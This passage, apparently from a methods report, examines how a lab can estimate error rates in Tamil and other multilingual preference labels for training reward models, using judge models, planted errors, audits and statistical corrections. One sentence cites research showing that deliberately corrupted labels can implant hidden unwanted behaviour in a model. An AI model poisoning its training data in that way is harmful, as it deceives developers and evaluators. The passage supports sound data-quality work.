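Researchers often skip that test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judge models in several languages or in languages with little data. Eight didn't check the judge against anything. Another 23 compared it with human or reference labels, but some did so only in a language where such labels already existed. One team built a model to judge dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Ten of the 33 papers used only GPT models.

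A lab can do better by having two outside speakers label 100 Tamil pairs that the judge has also labelled. This gives a fair estimate of how often the judge contradicts good labels, but not of how many errors it catches. If ten of the pod's labels on those pairs are wrong and the judge disagrees with seven of them, its true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. The lab can narrow that range by adding pairs from annotators it already suspects, though their mistakes may be easier to catch than those of honest annotators.

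### When the annotator used a chatbot

Suppose an annotator who can't read Tamil labels every pair with the choice of a chatbot that picks the better answer 70% of the time. The lab's judge is a similar model that agrees with the chatbot on 95% of pairs. The judge will flag only 5% of that annotator's labels, although 30% are wrong. It will flag 36% of the labels from a careful annotator who is wrong only 16% of the time, so ranking annotators by flag rate would put the one who can't read Tamil above the careful one.

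The models in *TaP* that agreed so closely with one another came from six developers, so a judge from another company might still approve about 90% of the copied labels.

Models can also share preferences that people don't have. Whitehouse and colleagues used one MENLO judge to train a small assistant, then had a different judge and human raters compare its answers with those of the original in ten languages. The judge preferred the trained assistant on 70% of pairs and the original on 10%, while the human raters preferred the trained assistant on 56% and the original on 35%. Both sets of ratings showed an improvement, but the judge's showed a much larger one.

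Gawande and Singh (2026) guarded against the simplest form of this problem in *IndicTalk*. They used one model to both write and grade conversations in nine Indian languages, so they added a second judge from another developer. A lab can take this precaution only if it knows which model produced the text or the labels, and a dishonest annotator won't say which chatbot he used.

The lab can look for annotators who may be copying a chatbot's answers by running several popular chatbots on the same pairs and comparing their choices with each annotator's. If one annotator matches a chatbot on 95% of pairs while the rest of the group matches it on 65%, it is worth checking that annotator's timing and pasted text. High agreement alone does not prove cheating. In *TaP*, one native speaker agreed with the model DeepSeek V2.5 on 90% of pairs but with the other two speakers on only 79% and 80%, and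 nothing in the study suggests that this person cheated.

Gold items that chatbots get wrong would be stronger evidence of whether an annotator is copying a chatbot. A lead annotator could write 100 Tamil pairs that differ in grammar or politeness, have the popular chatbots judge each pair with the answers in both orders, and keep 20 where the chatbots choose the worse answer and a second lead agrees which answer is better. A fluent annotator should get about 19 of the 20 right. Someone guessing would get about ten, and someone copying one of those chatbots would get almost none. The leads would have to replace the items whenever new models get them right, and they might struggle to find 20 in a language that chatbots handle well.

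## Does the trained model reveal whether its labels were good?

Labs collect preference labels to improve an assistant, so one way to judge the Tamil labels is to see whether they improved the assistant's Tamil. A clear improvement is good evidence that the labels did more good than harm. If nothing changes, the labels could be good or bad, because training tolerates many scattered errors and labels in other languages also improve an assistant's Tamil.

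### Training with and without one language

1. Train the assistant on the labels for every language.
2. Train a second copy in the same way, but leave out the Tamil labels.
3. Give both copies a few hundred new prompts from Tamil speakers.
4. Ask native speakers to choose the better answer to each prompt, without telling them which copy wrote it.

Only fluent readers can do the last step, and the research team has none. The readers must also be independent of the vendor and the lead annotator, because people who make the same mistakes as the annotators would prefer an assistant that had learned those mistakes. But at five minutes a pair, the readers need only about 33 hours for 400 comparisons, while annotators need about 670 hours for 8,000 labels. If the readers prefer the first copy in 60% of 400 comparisons, the true rate is probably between 55% and 65%.

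Two training runs on the same data can produce different assistants, so the lab should ideally train each copy more than once. It could also train a third copy on the same Tamil pairs with random labels. If that copy does as well as the first, the annotators' judgments contributed nothing that readers can notice.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar comparison in English. The researchers took Bai and colleagues' conversations and a set of Reddit summaries, and reversed the labels that differed from a model's choices (25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second). They trained one assistant on the original labels and another on the altered ones. Both beat the model they started from, but the altered labels produced larger gains on both datasets. The researchers concluded that the reversals had corrected more labels than they spoiled, though the result doesn't show which reversals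 were right.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would prefer answer A, and a share η of all labels end up the wrong way round at random. Then:

share of labels favoring A = (1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p)

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to work out what a reward model learns. If every careful annotator would prefer A and the error rate is η, the share of labels favoring A is 1 − η, and the reward model gives A a lead of ln((1 − η)/η). The lead is 2.2 with 10% errors, 1.4 with 20% and 0.4 with 40%. Random errors therefore weaken the preference for A but don't reverse it as long as the error rate is below 50%.

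Errors that annotators share can teach the reward model the wrong preference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Tamil labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, about 90% of the labels are right for every kind of pair. But the 100 errors might instead cover every pair that compares a natural answer with one that sounds like a textbook, because everyone in the language pod believes formal Tamil is better. The labels then contain no evidence against preferring textbook Tamil, and the reward model learns to prefer it with high confidence. More labels from the same annotators would help with scattered errors but would reinforce this one.

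*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) shows that deliberately corrupted labels can implant unwanted behaviour in a model. Ordinary quality tests may miss this behaviour.

### How many random errors can training tolerate?

Several researchers have measured this by reversing labels on purpose. All the experiments below used English data that already contained errors, so "no added errors" doesn't mean every label was right.

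Wang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on conversations and on summaries. An assistant wrote 20 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the assistant's ordinary answer. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the pick.

| Model and data | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
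| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

On average, reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the win rate from 76.0% to 71.6%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop that small, a lab would need about 1,600 comparisons for each of the two assistants. A lab that ran only 400 could therefore miss a very serious labelling problem.

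The same study also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model. The average win rate fell from about 77% to 70% with 20% of labels reversed, and to 60% with 40% reversed.

Changing the training method can limit the damage. Normally, the labels that contradict the reward model most strongly also change it most, and many of those labels are errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues replace the usual loss, the quantity that training minimizes, with

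loss = −log((e^d + a) / (e^d + 1))

In this formula, d is the score of the answer the label favors minus the score of the other answer, and a = η/(1 − η) for an assumed error rate η. When a = 0, the formula is the usual loss. Under the usual loss, a label that favors an answer trailing by 4 points pushes the scores with a strength of 0.98 out of a possible 1. With an assumed error rate of 20%, the strength falls to 0.05. On summaries with 40% of labels reversed, the modified loss raised Llama's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%.

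The lab doesn't need to know the exact error rate, as long as its assumed rate is high enough. But the proof requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong for any given pair. If most of the pod prefers textbook Tamil, the method will treat the few annotators who disagree as the source of the errors.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. Average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random, and to 53.2% when all of them were. A random label favors the better answer about half the time, so randomizing half the labels is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of them. Accuracy on safety questions held up best, staying above 74% in every test except the one with entirely random labels.

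### Errors on close pairs

Real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. To test whether this unevenness matters, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' 160,800 training pairs with different sets of labels reversed.

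| Labels reversed | Test pairs on which the small reward model changed its preference |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did nearly as much damage as making all the labels random. Experiments with random errors may therefore understate the harm of honest mistakes. But many labels on close pairs reflect taste, and a lab is unlikely to get a whole dataset's close pairs wrong in the same direction unless its annotators share a bias.

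Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by how often it agrees with labels they held back from training. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered this figure by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion.

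### Testing the reward model without a Tamil reader

A lab can also hold back some of its Tamil labels, train a reward model on the rest and see how many of the held-back labels the model predicts correctly. This needs no Tamil reader. If the annotators clicked at random, the model will predict only about half correctly. If they were right on 84% of pairs and their errors were scattered, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the labels.

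A reward model's high accuracy on held-back labels is weak evidence that the labels are good. If the annotators always chose the longer answer, the model could learn that rule and predict nearly every label. Low accuracy is a useful warning, but it can also mean that the answers in each pair were similar in quality or that the model is weak in Tamil.

The scores a reward model gives during training are even less informative. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on unaltered labels to check the picks. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. A lab watching only those scores would think its assistant was improving. Reward models trained on worse labels also relied more on answer length. The correlation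 between score and length rose from 0.16 with no added errors to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

Developers trained an assistant called Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a widely used English dataset scored by a language model, before anyone noticed that some of its labels were bad. Staff at Argilla, which makes annotation software, later sorted the examples by score, read some of them, and found answers with the top score of 10 alongside highly critical written assessments. Argilla switched to a different set of ratings from the same dataset and trained its own assistant, Notus, which differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. According to Wu, the corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people discovered the fault only by inspecting the data months after its release. A lab that cannot read Tamil would have to hire someone to inspect a Tamil dataset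 this way.

### Can English labels replace Tamil ones?

Leaving out the Tamil labels tests them fairly only if labels in other languages don't already provide the same benefit. Early evidence suggested that they might. In 2024, Dang and colleagues used labels from a reward model to train an assistant on different mixtures of languages. GPT-4 then compared each trained version with the original assistant in 23 languages. The version trained only on English won 46.4% of comparisons and lost 38.9%, with the rest tied. The version trained on five languages won 54.4%, and the version trained on all 23 won 54.0%, using the same total number of prompts.

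The assistant trained on five languages won 54.9% of comparisons in the 18 languages it had no labels for. Removing one language from a large mixture may therefore make little difference, however good its labels are. But the preference learned in this experiment was rather general. One answer in each non-English pair was a machine translation from English, and the reward model ranked that answer lower 91% of the time. An assistant could learn from a few languages to avoid translated-sounding text, and then avoid it in others too.

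In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2025), Hong, Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained in English could even beat those trained in the language being tested. They trained reward models on about 86,000 English pairs and others on versions of the same pairs in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then tested them all on translated versions of RewardBench. The table averages the results for the four languages.

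| Starting model | Trained in the tested language | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Labels in the target language may matter less than people suppose. A model that can already handle Korean may be able to learn what makes a good answer from English labels and apply it to Korean. Hong and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. They found that English training changed the model's internal representations of text least, which would preserve its existing abilities in other languages.

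There is good reason to believe the other explanation, that the target-language data was worse. All of it was machine-translated from the English set, so no Korean or Chinese annotator had judged any of it. Even in the original pool, a reward model rather than people had labelled 60,000 of the roughly 108,000 pairs.

The detailed results also suggest that the translations are at fault. The 7B model trained on Chinese scored 69.6% on the Chinese test, but the one trained on Spanish scored 73.2% on the same test. Both were trained on the same preferences, so the labels can't explain the difference. Alibaba, a Chinese company, presumably trained Qwen on a great deal of Chinese text, so poor Chinese translations are a more likely cause than the model being weak at Chinese.

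The averages also hide a large weakness in Chinese chat, which resembles a question about necklaces more than code does. The English-trained models scored between 55% and 59% on chat, while the Chinese-trained ones scored between 68% and 70%. English training helped most with reasoning, a category that includes maths and computer code, which machine translation can easily garble.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) also found that using a reward model across languages generally worked better than training a new one on machine-translated labels. The two studies provide good evidence against translating English labels into Tamil to train a reward model, but little evidence about labels from careful Tamil speakers. A translated test also contains few of the differences in politeness and naturalness that such speakers would notice.

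Native speakers' labels seem to help with local knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that a modest number of them improved models' cultural awareness more than a larger set of generic preference data did. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with nine starting models, found that training data in the target language helped more in languages with less available text, such as Swahili and Telugu. Transfer from other languages was also less effective for these languages. Even when transfer worked, English was often not the best source. For two Qwen models, Chinese improved most from training in Bengali. Tamil is related to Telugu, so a lab shouldn't assume that English labels will be enough for Tamil.

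### Keeping only consistent rankings

Training results can also help a lab decide which labels to keep. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven models' answers to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages five times, with the answers in different orders. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers came first all five times. Devine then trained assistants on either all the prompts or only those with the most consistent rankings, and GPT-4 Turbo scored their answers out of 10 in six languages.

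| Training prompts | Average chat score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 |
| All | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 |
| Random 50% | 7.47 |

The consistent half beat the random half in all six languages, so the choice of prompts probably mattered. But GPT-4, which produced the labels, could repeat a mistaken ranking five times, and GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the results, might make the same mistake. Consistent rankings may also have helped simply because they came from prompts with one clearly good answer and one clearly bad one.

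A separate reading test gives another reason for caution. The starting model answered 66.4% of questions correctly across 12 languages, and training on all the prompts lowered this to 53.5%. The models trained on the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25% of prompts scored 66.2%, 60.2% and 66.9%. The 50% model's lower score is hard to explain unless results vary considerably between training runs, in which case Devine's chat results could vary too.

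A lab could try the same approach with human labels by training on all of them and then only on pairs where annotators agreed. NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer3 in a similar way. But if the agreement comes from a shared mistake or from copying, filtering will increase the share of bad labels.

### When a judge model measures the improvement

Using a judge model to compare finished assistants can mislead a lab that has no fluent readers. One example is the small assistant, described earlier, that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with a MENLO judge. The table gives the average scores out of 5 from a different judge and from human raters in the same ten languages.

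| Who compared them | Original's average score | Trained version's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |
| Human raters | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |

The judge and the raters gave the original almost the same score, but the judge's scores rose more than twice as much as the raters' did. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native writing. If so, the assistant partly learned to write in a style that judge models score highly.

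The human result is still encouraging, but it doesn't prove that MENLO's labels caused the improvement. MENLO doesn't compare the assistant with one trained using the same judge before the judge had learned from the labels. The test also left out questions about local facts, which the judges handled badly.

The evidence of improvement in the other 37 language varieties in MENLO comes entirely from judge models, including GPT-4.1, whose scores showed an even larger gain of 1.16 points across all 47. The human test also had only about 30 prompts per language, too few to show reliably whether the assistant improved in any one language.

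## How precisely can a lab know its error rate in one language?

The direct way to find an error rate is an audit, in which independent fluent speakers re-examine a random sample of labels. An audit of 100 Tamil labels can distinguish an error rate of about 8% from one of about 33%, but not 5% from 14%. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise. Once the sample is large enough, the main remaining obstacles are the auditors' own mistakes and the many response pairs on which careful people disagree.

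### Eight errors in a hundred

Suppose the auditors check 100 labels from a set of 8,000 and find 8 wrong. Another random 100 might have contained 5 wrong labels, or 12. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that would fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of labels found wrong, n is the number audited, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 errors in 100 audited labels, the interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

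| Labels audited | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.2–18.8% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1–15.0% |
| 400 | 32 | 5.7–11.1% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6.5–9.8% |

An audit that finds no errors in 100 labels is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%. If 3% of the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. For an audit that finds no errors in n labels, the corresponding error rate is about 3/n.

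The size of the dataset hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate unless the audit covers a large part of the data. A sample of 100 labels gives almost as precise an estimate for a dataset of 800,000 labels as for one of 8,000. HelpSteer3 has only about 170 Indonesian pairs, so the lab could audit all of them.

The lab has to draw the sample itself, because a vendor could pick its best work. The interval applies only to existing labels, since different annotators may produce next month's. The lab also learns little about individual annotators. In a pod of eight, each would have only 12 or 13 labels in a sample of 100, and one error in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.5% to 35%.

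### Forty-seven languages

Auditing 100 labels in each of MENLO's 47 language varieties would take about 780 hours if two auditors each spent five minutes per label. Auditing 400 in each would take about 3,130 hours. Finding 94 independent auditors, two per variety, might be harder than paying them. MENLO has only about 137 pairs per variety, so even the smaller audit would re-examine nearly three-quarters of the dataset.

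With 47 languages, some will look bad by chance. If exactly 8% of the labels in each language were wrong, the best result would typically be 2 or 3 errors in 100 audited labels and the worst 14 or 15. The lab should audit a fresh sample from the worst-looking language before replacing its annotators.

Combining the 4,700 audited labels would give the average error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, but a very high error rate in one language would barely change that average. If half the labels in one language were wrong and 8% were wrong in each of the other 46, the average would be less than one point higher than if the rate were 8% in all 47.

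### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

The intervals above assume that the auditors are always right. Two numbers describe how often they are. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that an auditor rejects, and specificity is the share of right labels that she accepts. If the lab knows both, it can correct the result:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

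For example, if auditors with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% reject 20% of the labels, the estimated error rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. At that rate, 143 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the auditors reject about 114 of them. They also reject about 86 of the 857 correct labels, for a total of 200 rejections.

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, and the arithmetic is the same for human auditors.

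If these auditors had rejected only 8 labels in 100, the formula would give an impossible error rate of −3%. They wrongly reject 10% of good labels, so they would reject about 10 in 100 even if every label were right. Eight rejections are therefore compatible with a dataset that has no errors.

The correction also widens the interval, because it divides any sampling error by sensitivity + specificity − 1. A divisor of 0.70 makes the interval 1.4 times as wide, and a divisor of 0.30 makes it more than three times as wide. If auditors guess, the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined.

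### Measuring auditors with planted errors

The lab doesn't know its auditors' sensitivity or specificity in Tamil, because nobody on the team can check their decisions. It can estimate both with planted errors, the test described earlier for lead annotators. The lab mixes reversed and untouched labels from clear pairs into the audit. The share of reversed labels the auditors reject estimates their sensitivity, and the share of untouched labels they accept estimates their specificity.

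These estimates have margins of error. The table continues the example in which the auditors reject 20% of ordinary labels and the corrected rate is 14%. Its intervals are approximate because they use the simple version of the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper.

| Ordinary labels audited | Labels in the planted test | 95% interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None (sensitivity and specificity already known) | 3–25% |
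| 100 | 20 reversed, 20 untouched | 0–34% |
| 100 | 40 reversed, 160 untouched | 2–27% |
| 400 | 40 reversed, 160 untouched | 6–23% |

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because correct labels greatly outnumber wrong ones. In this example, the lab gets the narrowest interval by leaving four or five labels untouched for every one it reverses.

The planted set doesn't need to contain the same share of wrong labels as the real data. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate when the two shares differ, as long as the auditors treat right and wrong labels the same way in both sets. That condition is doubtful here, because a reversed label on a clear pair is easier to catch than a preference for an answer with "der Mädchen" in it. If the auditors reject 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the true error rate is 20%, not 14%. They may also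 accept a smaller share of right labels on ordinary pairs than on the clear, untouched ones. If they accept only 85% on ordinary pairs, the estimate falls from 20% to 11%. Subtler planted errors would reduce the problem.

Measuring the error rates of people or judge models once, in English, and using them for every language would be cheaper but risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the risk for judge models. When Mistral Large marked two other models' answers to biology questions, its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of rates for both could lead a lab to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. Fiedler compared models, not languages, but if a judge's error rates differ this much between two sets of answers to the same questions, a lab shouldn't assume that they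 will carry over from English to Tamil.

### Close pairs have no right answer

An audit needs a definition of a wrong label, and for many pairs there isn't one. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right answer or have a rule for settling disputes, but preference labels often meet neither condition.

Suppose the auditors choose the answer they prefer and contradict 30% of the labels. If careful people agree on 73% of pairs, sensitivity and specificity are both 73%, and the formula gives an error rate of about 7%. But if careful people agree on 70% of pairs, the estimate is 0%, and if they agree on 76%, it is 12%. The lab rarely knows the agreement rate to within three points, so this kind of audit can't measure a modest error rate.

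One solution is to count errors only on clear-cut pairs. Two auditors judge each pair separately, without seeing the existing label. If both rate the same answer "better" or "much better", the pair is clear-cut, and a label favouring the other answer is an error. In an audit of 400 pairs, 220 might be clear-cut, with 18 wrong labels among them. The error rate would be 8%, with an interval of 5% to 13%.

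The result doesn't cover the other 180 pairs, where honest mistakes are probably more common. Wu's experiments, described earlier, suggest that errors on close pairs can badly damage a reward model. But a lab may not train its reward model on every close pair. Wang and colleagues excluded HelpSteer3 pairs with a combined label of zero from reward-model training, and a lab that does the same can exclude those pairs from the audit too.

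A lab could also let auditors mark labels as ambiguous. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), a person checked 500 labels and marked each correct, wrong or ambiguous. Those weren't preference labels, but the method would work for them. If auditors marked 8 labels in 100 wrong and 20 ambiguous, the lab could report an error rate between 8% and 28%.

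The last option is to give up on an error rate and report two agreement figures. If the auditors agree with each other on 74% of pairs and with the existing labels on 72%, the labels are about as good as another auditor's would be. If they agree with the labels on only 62%, something is wrong. Agreement that low is what the lab would see if half the labels were random and the rest were as good as the auditors' own:

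0.5 × 74% + 0.5 × 50% = 62%

This comparison can reveal a severe labeling problem but not a small one. With 400 pairs, the agreement rate is uncertain by four or five percentage points, and each point of lost agreement corresponds to about four more random labels in every hundred.

### Combining a small audit with a judge model

A judge model can check all 8,000 Tamil labels, but it makes many mistakes. Auditors make fewer but can check only a few hundred labels. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, combines the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give this version for yes-or-no verdicts:

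error rate = judge's rejection rate on the unaudited labels − (judge's rejection rate − auditors' rejection rate on the audited labels)

For example, the judge rejects 34% of the 7,800 unaudited labels. On the 200 audited labels, it rejects 66 (33%) and the auditors reject 18 (9%). The judge's rejection rate is therefore 24 points too high, and the estimate is 34% − 24% = 10%. This is higher than the 9% from the audit alone because the judge rejected a slightly smaller share of the audited labels than of the rest, which suggests that the audited sample was a little better than average.

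Because the audited labels are a random sample, the subtraction removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. If some annotators copied a chatbot that tends to agree with the judge, the judge will approve too many of their labels, but comparing its verdicts with the auditors' on the sample will reveal this. The method can't remove the auditors' bias, because it treats their verdicts as correct.

It can also make the estimate less precise. A weak judge disagrees with the auditors on many labels, in ways that vary from sample to sample. A tuned version therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

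error rate = auditors' rate + λ × (judge's rate on unaudited labels − judge's rate on audited labels)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. The table shows both versions for a true error rate of 10%, with 200 labels audited and 7,800 judged. The audit alone would have a margin of ±4.2 points.

| Judge is right about | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ | Share of audits saved |
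|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of labels | ±7.9 points | ±4.2 points | under 1% |
| 70% | ±6.9 | ±4.0 | 6% |
| 80% | ±5.9 | ±3.8 | 17% |
| 90% | ±4.3 | ±3.3 | 39% |
| 95% | ±3.1 | ±2.7 | 61% |

The last column uses a rule from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026). If the judge has checked far more items than people have, the share of human work it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its verdicts and theirs. A judge that assesses 70% of labels correctly has a correlation of just 0.25 here, because only 10% of these labels are wrong and so most of its rejections are false alarms.

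Current models may not do much better than that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with human preferences on 39,716 pairs, excluding ties, and found that they matched on 68%. In this example, a judge with that accuracy would save a lab about 10 of its 200 audits, or 5%. The study doesn't separate the results by language, so the figure for Tamil could be lower.

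If the judge is poor at Tamil, the best λ is close to zero, and using the judge makes almost no difference. The lab has to work out λ from Tamil data, though. A judge that is right 90% of the time in English would have a λ of about 0.48. Using that weight in Tamil, where the same judge is right only 70% of the time, would give a margin of ±4.6 points, which is wider than the margin without a judge. Mehrabi and colleagues likewise conclude that developers must validate a judge in each language before using it.

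The older correction formula requires an even more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues asked when it is better to have people measure a judge's mistakes than judge the answers directly. When half the answers are good and the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it has to be right about 85% of the time for measuring its mistakes to be the better use of people's time. By the same formula, it has to be right about 93% of the time when the error rate is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

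Using a judge without any audit is far riskier. Gao and colleagues tested this on translation data that had a full set of human scores for comparison. When they relied on one judge alone, its 95% intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. Combining the same judge with some human scores produced intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. They also warn that the usual calculation can understate the uncertainty when people have scored only a few items.

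These formulas require the lab to choose the audited labels at random. A lab may prefer to audit more of the labels that the judge rejected, since those are more often wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume earlier results don't influence the choice of items. A simpler approach is to audit 100 rejected labels and 100 accepted ones, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all labels. If 20 of the rejected labels and 5 of the accepted ones are wrong, and the judge rejected 34% of all labels, the estimated error rate is 0.34 × 20% + 0.66 × 5%, or about 10%.

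### Making languages comparable

Audits in two languages use different auditors, who may not be equally strict. If the Tamil auditors reject 12% of labels and the Korean auditors 6%, the Tamil labels may be worse, or the Tamil auditors may be stricter.

Translation researchers have the same problem. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, asked professional translators to score machine translations between English and 14 other languages on a scale from 1 (a different meaning) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). Every translator also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each containing a machine translation and a human translation of the same text. The researchers already had agreed scores for these pairs. If the agreed average was 3.0 and a translator's average was 3.2, the researchers subtracted 0.2 from all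 of that translator's other scores.

To adjust a whole language, they took the median score for each sentence and averaged the medians. This changed some languages' scores a lot. For translation into English, Bulgarian rose from 3.70 to 4.19 and Slovenian fell from 4.88 to 4.47. Hindi fell from 4.94 to 4.64 while Portuguese rose from 4.61 to 4.65, which put Portuguese just ahead. The new order is more plausible because Portuguese is closer to English and the system had far more Portuguese training text.

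Licht and colleagues had no true scores to compare these with, so they relied on such expectations and on an automatic measure of translation quality. The correlation between that measure and the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.85 after the adjustment. They acknowledge that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing an English sentence with a Hindi one, but they assume that people apply the same standard to both. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) used the same approach to compare translation quality across many more language pairs.

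The method carries over to preference labels only in part. Subtracting a constant makes a strict translator's scores comparable with a lenient one's, but on a preference scale it would move every label towards the first answer. The lab can instead use shared English pairs to compare how readily auditors call a pair clear-cut. If the Tamil auditors call 70% of the shared pairs clear-cut and the Korean auditors only 50%, the lab should allow for that difference when comparing their counts of clear-cut pairs in their own languages.

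HelpSteer3's multilingual labels cluster closer to a tie than its other labels, possibly because Translated's annotators were more cautious. If both vendors had labelled a few hundred of the same English pairs, Wang and colleagues could also have checked this.

Shared English pairs can't show how well an auditor knows Tamil. Licht and colleagues designed their scale to measure meaning much more than fluency, partly because they considered fluency more subjective, but preference labels often depend on fluency. Translating the shared pairs into every language wouldn't solve this, because the translator would decide how natural each answer sounded.

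### What developers disclose

HelpSteer3 and MENLO are two of the largest recent multilingual preference datasets. The table shows what their papers' accounts of quality control disclose.

| | HelpSteer3, multilingual part (2025) | MENLO (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 13 | 47 varieties |
| Agreement in each language | Not disclosed (one figure for all 13) | Disclosed |
| Number of labels audited | Not disclosed | Not disclosed (experts labelled "a subset") |
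| Error rate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Share of labels rejected | Not disclosed (the filter's rules are public) | Not disclosed |
| Independence of auditors | No outside auditors mentioned | Experts also gave the annotators feedback |

Whitehouse and colleagues disclose more about individual languages, with a separate agreement figure for almost every combination of language and quality. Wang and colleagues do list the countries where their annotators were, which allows a rough check. For example, Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual pairs, and 1.9% of the multilingual annotators were in Indonesia. They also checked about 100 randomly chosen conversations before labelling began, because they had replaced some of the earlier replies with text from other models. They found few problems, but they don't report how many labels they checked, if any.

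Two papers can't show what developers do in general, and a lab may run audits it never publishes. A lab could report the clear-cut audit above in two sentences: "Two auditors hired independently of the vendor checked 400 Tamil labels, sampled at random after filtering. Of the 220 clear-cut pairs, 18 had wrong labels (8%, 95% interval 5–13%)." It would also need to say how many labels the filtering removed, since a vendor can reach a low error rate by discarding every pair on which its annotators disagreed.
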